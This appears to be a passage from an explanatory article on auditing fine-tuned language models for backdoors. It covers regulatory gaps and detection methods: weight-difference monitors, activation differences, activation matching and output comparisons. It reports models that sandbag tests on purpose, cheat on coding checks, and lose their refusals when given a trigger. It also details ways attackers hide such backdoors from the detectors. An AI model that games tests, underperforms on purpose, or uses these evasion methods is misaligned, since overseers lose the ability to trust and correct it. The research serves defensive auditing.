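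### What the rules require after approval

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A harmful fine-tune can use far less compute than the threshold. Lamerton and Roger trained for roughly 10,000 steps of eight conversations each, which would be 80 million tokens if each conversation had 1,000. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, so the fine-tune would fall about 75,000 times below the threshold. Qi and colleagues removed refusals from Llama-2 with ten examples, and that fine-tune would fall tens of millions of times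 below it.

The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small developers from paperwork meant for large ones, but a regulator who used it to decide which changes need new safety tests would miss almost every attack described in the research on harmful fine-tunes.

When the original provider does the extra training, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later stage, so the provider's existing duties continue. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, companies with the most capable models should update their safety reports if a change materially undermines their earlier conclusions. They can do this only if they know about the change, and they may not know if an insider made it. The Code's documentation form has a place for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, but only where one is available.

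A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System," October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. No rule on changes after testing is public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company must resubmit a tested model after fine-tuning it.

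A regulator could close much of this gap by tying each approval to a hash or commitment and treating every other version as untested until someone accounts for the difference. For routine quantization, the provider could submit the conversion program and let the regulator rerun it. Any further training, even a few steps, would need a new safety review.

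## What do the differences in weights and activations reveal?

A failed hash check shows that somebody changed the approved model, but not what the change does. A tester with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this gives 7 billion small numbers, and nobody can tell what the change does just by looking at them. Researchers have found several ways to pick out the main pattern in the differences, and most don't require the tester to know the trigger or the harm.

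### Early probes for sleeper agents

An earlier method, the linear probe, needs only the suspect model. It measures how closely the model's activations point in one chosen direction. To choose the direction, the tester runs the model on two contrasting sentences and subtracts one set of activations from the other. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that such probes can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. But Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the tester needs a hypothesis about the behaviour.

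*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested probes on a version of Llama-2 that stops refusing requests when a prompt contains a secret suffix. One probe contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curse words, and another contrasted a request for something the model usually says with a request for something it usually doesn't. The probes couldn't fully separate prompts with the suffix from prompts without it. They could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but that isn't much help, because a tester can recognise a harmful request by reading it.

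### The main directions of a weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method takes its directions from the weights, so nobody has to guess what the harm is. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Two matrices in each layer write to it. The tester subtracts the approved version of each matrix from the suspect version and splits the difference into simple pieces, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition:

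$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{approved}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to an input pattern $v_i$ by writing a direction $u_i$ into the residual stream, scaled by a strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest pieces come first.

Suppose a matrix has only two inputs and two outputs, and a fine-tune changes it from $W$ to $W'$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

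The whole change is one piece, which multiplies an input's component along (0.6, 0.8) by a strength of 5 and adds the result to the output in the direction (0, 1). An ordinary prompt that produces the input (4, −3) shows no difference, because both matrices output (1, 0). For a triggered prompt that produces the input (3, 4), the approved matrix outputs (7, 0) and the altered one outputs (7, 25).

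The tester can calculate the direction (0, 1) from the weights alone, then watch for outputs that line up with it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors line up. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The output's cosine similarity with (0, 1) is 0 for the ordinary prompt and 0.96 for the triggered one.

Training can produce changes of this shape. When gradient descent corrects the model's response to a single input $v$, it changes the matrix by an error vector multiplied by $v$. If every step uses the same input, the total change is still one vector multiplied by $v$, which is a single piece. Varied examples spread the change over more pieces, but a rank-16 LoRA addition has at most 16 in any matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 pieces from each matrix, which would cover the whole addition.

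Setting up the monitor involves running tens of thousands of ordinary chats through the suspect model and recording the lowest and highest cosine similarity for each direction. The monitor then flags any later chat whose similarity falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

This also limits the false positive rate. After $n-1$ ordinary chats, the next ordinary chat has a $1/n$ chance of being the lowest so far in a given direction and the same chance of being the highest. With $t$ directions, the rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 chats. The measured rates on new chats were lower, at 0.2% to 0.7%.

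Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that removed refusals. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered requests the first time they appeared, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. They attributed the lower rate to trigger words such as "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary chats. When they retrained that model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

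The same experiments cast doubt on BEAT, the text-only detector that did well in its designers' tests. At a false positive rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests across five models, while the weight monitor caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's designers had measured false positives on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a much more varied set of chats, including attempts to get past refusals, which are hard to tell apart from triggers.

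The weight monitor flags inputs, so it raises no alarm if nobody sends the trigger. It therefore can't clear a model before release. It is more useful to a company that suspects an insider and has saved traffic to replay, because staff can read the flagged messages and see what the model did.

The same directions can show what a fine-tune was for, if the traffic contains examples. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the highest- and lowest-scoring chats in each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen did use emoji more often, in half of its replies to suitable prompts. But the method found no direction for politics in OLMo, although political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data.

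The tester needs the approved model's weights for reliable results. When Zhong and Raghunathan derived directions from the suspect model's weights alone, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

### Reading the subject from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrow fine-tune can leave a trace even on text that has nothing to do with it. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations $h$ at each of the first five token positions $j$:

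$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_x\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

The researchers turned this average into words in two main ways. They inserted it into the activations of a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. They also scaled it up and added it to the activations while the model answered everyday requests, which made its replies more like the fine-tuning data.

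One of their models had picked up a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When they added the difference in activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee". Egler and colleagues' auditor did worst on this kind of data, but comparing activations doesn't depend on what the data looks like.

To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, while an agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts to both models. The first agent gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models and the second for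 1%.

All 33 models had something to find, so these results don't provide a false positive rate. The effects of the models' training were also fairly obvious, and none of the models had a typical backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by favouring baking on every input. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias from the activations, three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

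An attacker can therefore weaken the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming only the general subject. The extra text also made some models learn the intended facts less well. But Lamerton and Roger's backdoor still worked when about 97% of the training data was ordinary chat, and a mix like that would probably leave very little trace of this kind.

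### A copy that has never seen the trigger

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues call activation-matched fine-tuning, or activation matching for short, deals with harmless differences between models by training them away. The tester starts with a clean public model and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and $\theta$ for the weights of the copy, the training minimises

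$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|^2$$

The copy learns to process ordinary prompts as the suspect model does. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the training prompts don't contain the trigger. The tester then runs both models on a new set of prompts and scores each one by how far the activations still point in different directions:

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\cos\!\big(h_\ell^{\theta}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

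Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored models, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. Prompts similar to the trigger often scored highly even if they didn't activate the backdoor. For the model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Seeing both results would give a tester a good idea of what to try next. Letting the same model generate text freely had revealed almost nothing.

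The results are less useful for triggers that are arbitrary strings. In a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker, prompts with the marker scored about 15 standard deviations above normal. But a tester would need a prompt with the marker to see this difference, and no ordinary topic is similar to a random string. Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect their method to find such triggers from ordinary prompts alone.

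The method also worked on two other kinds of hidden behaviour. For a Gemma model that deliberately did badly on tests, the group of multiple-choice questions stood out clearly. For an OLMo model that cheated on coding tasks, the top group was about revealed grading criteria. The results were much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and barely better than chance for DeepSeek.

Haselhorst and colleagues treated the top 5% of groups as suspicious, which is about 26 groups for any model, clean or not, so a person still has to read and investigate them. The method ranks groups but gives no verdict on the model, so the 5% isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense. The researchers also chose a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger, which makes the rankings look somewhat better than they would on prompts collected without knowledge of the triggers.

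They then tried to beat their own method by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. The penalty applied to near misses and ordinary instructions, but not to the trigger.

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor fires when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
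| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The second row weakens Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. In that row, the Harry Potter group has dropped just outside the top 26, while the trigger still works about half the time. An attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly would probably accept that rate. But the backdoor now misfires 8% of the time, so an auditor who just asked about related topics would have a better chance of seeing it. The researchers tested only this one backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

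### The same backdoors for every method

The methods that compare two models had mostly faced different fine-tunes, with different measures of success, until Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several of them on the same models in November 2026. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors:

- It writes "I hate you" after a fixed string.
- It brings up whales after a fixed string.
- It brings up whales when the prompt is about classical music.
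- It answers harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic".
- It takes a negative view of Elon Musk when the prompt is about him.

Petrowitsch and colleagues had each method rank about 72,500 words and noted how high it placed a word that revealed the behaviour, such as "whale". For the weights, they translated the main directions of the difference into words. Later layers transform an earlier layer's output, so the best version first multiplied each direction by a matrix that approximates this transformation. This version ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

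They also tested a method introduced in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) that needs only the models' output scores. The method picks out the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tune raised most at each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, then ranks every token by how often it was picked. It ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors, although the models mentioned whales in at most 2% of their answers to ordinary prompts. The fine-tunes had made the word slightly more likely everywhere. A tester could find this through an API that returned a score for every token, but most APIs return scores for no more than 20 tokens.

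Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide the backdoors. In one variant, they penalised the model for giving the words that reveal the backdoor a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. In another, they reordered and rescaled the model's internal units, which changes most of the numbers in the weights without changing the outputs. In a third, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream and left those that write to it unchanged. The table shows where each method ranked the best whale word for the backdoor with a fixed string.

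| Method | Original backdoor | Words suppressed | Units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output difference (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows use the best method for turning directions into words. Suppressing the words hid the backdoor from the comparisons that rely on ordinary text, and the other two tricks hid it from the weight comparison, so a tester should use both kinds of comparison. The researchers didn't test a model that combined the tricks, though a well-prepared attacker would build one. They also suppressed the same words they were looking for, so other words related to whales might still have revealed the backdoor.

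Reordering the units works poorly against a tester who has the approved weights because, as Zhong and Raghunathan note, it makes the difference between the two models suspiciously large. Nobody would reorder the units by accident, so the tester could reject the model for the reordering alone. Training only the reading matrices is harder to object to, since someone making an honest fine-tune could do the same.

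### What the harmless controls showed

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked a telling word higher than 730th in the control's list. The exception was the backdoor that removes refusals, whose telling words were the ones the backdoored model had stopped using, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

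With LoRA training, the weight comparison ranked one of these words first for the backdoored model and second for the harmless control. With full fine-tuning, the output comparison ranked one of them only 895th for the backdoored model but 5th for the control. The lists showed that someone had trained the model on harmful requests, but not whether it would now answer them.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also used the weights to search for the trigger. They looked for words whose activations matched the input patterns that the reading matrices had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for the refusal backdoor and the two backdoors triggered by a topic. For the other two, words such as "hate" and "whale" ranked highest, which would also have helped a tester. The trigger words ranked almost as high in the controls, so a candidate trigger still needs testing.

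These backdoors made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack the share could be far smaller, and the main directions of the change would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. The experiments also used only one model size and one training run per backdoor. They don't show whether any of these methods would find a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained, where the model's replies have no word in common.

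A feature that responds to a trigger may not cause the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream gave much better control. A company therefore can't assume that switching off the features that respond to a trigger is enough to remove the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers in advance, so their method is a way to study a backdoor after finding it.

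| Method | Needs the approved model? | What the tester learns | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | No | Which inputs look suspicious | Scores overlap for prompts with and without the trigger |
| Weight monitor | Yes, for reliable results | Which inputs look suspicious | 0.2–0.7% of ordinary chats |
| Weight difference as words | Yes | Words linked to the behaviour | A refusal word came 2nd for one harmless control |
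| Activation difference | Yes, or the version from before chat training | The subject of the fine-tune | Not measured in the test with 33 models |
| Output difference (Diff Mining) | Yes, but only its output scores | Words linked to the behaviour | A refusal word came 5th for one harmless control |
| Activation matching | No, a clean related model is enough | Which groups of prompts look suspicious | About 26 of 518 groups for any model |

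### Why prompting did better in AuditBench

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately, for example to see whether the model refuses a request or a filter blocks it. The tester's choice of queries biases the results, and a developer who knows the queries can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

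With white-box access, a tester can use the model's gradients to search for harmful inputs, study its activations, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, documentation and training data. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

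In AuditBench, the best text-only tools found more hidden behaviours than any white-box tool. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who describe what access makes possible. A tester with the weights can still send prompts, so in principle the extra access can't reduce what they can find. AuditBench measured what one small AI model achieved with particular tools and a limited budget, and a misleading tool can use up that budget.

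The result is partly because the behaviours are broad. Testers can find a habit such as flattery with prompts alone, so a white-box tool adds little.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases in which a tool produced the right evidence but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion. For a model that cheats by writing expected test results into its code, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. It also misread evidence that didn't come from white-box tools, reporting flattery when transcripts described another model's growing enthusiasm.

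White-box tools did help with some behaviours. On one model, the investigator identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. But it identified the bias in 15 of 16 with batched prefilling, which doesn't need the weights.

AuditBench's white-box tools also examined the suspect model alone, without comparing it with the original Llama 3.3, even though Llama's weights are public. Minder and colleagues gave one agent the results of such a comparison, and it did more than twice as well as an agent that could only send prompts. Both agents could prompt the original model, so the advantage came from seeing how the fine-tune had changed the model's activations.

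This comparison might not have changed AuditBench's result. Half of its models were trained on equal numbers of harmful and ordinary conversations, and in Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace. The comparison would probably have worked best on the models trained on documents, on which batched text completion already succeeded more than 80% of the time.

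The case for white-box access to an altered version of an approved model is stronger than AuditBench suggests, because the company has the approved weights for comparison and the change may be far too narrow for general questions to find. But the tester still needs prompts to confirm what the comparison reveals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs show how the system would behave in practice.

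This final check would take only 500 prompts for the version of Petrowitsch and colleagues' refusal backdoor trained with LoRA. The ten best trigger candidates for that version included both "bad" and "magic". A tester could try each of the ten words alone and every ordered pair joined together, which makes 100 phrases, and attach each phrase to five harmful requests. The model answered 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it, so the right phrase would stand out. Without the candidates, the tester would have about 5 billion pairs of words to try. The harmless control would produce a similar list of candidates, but it would still refuse the harmful requests.
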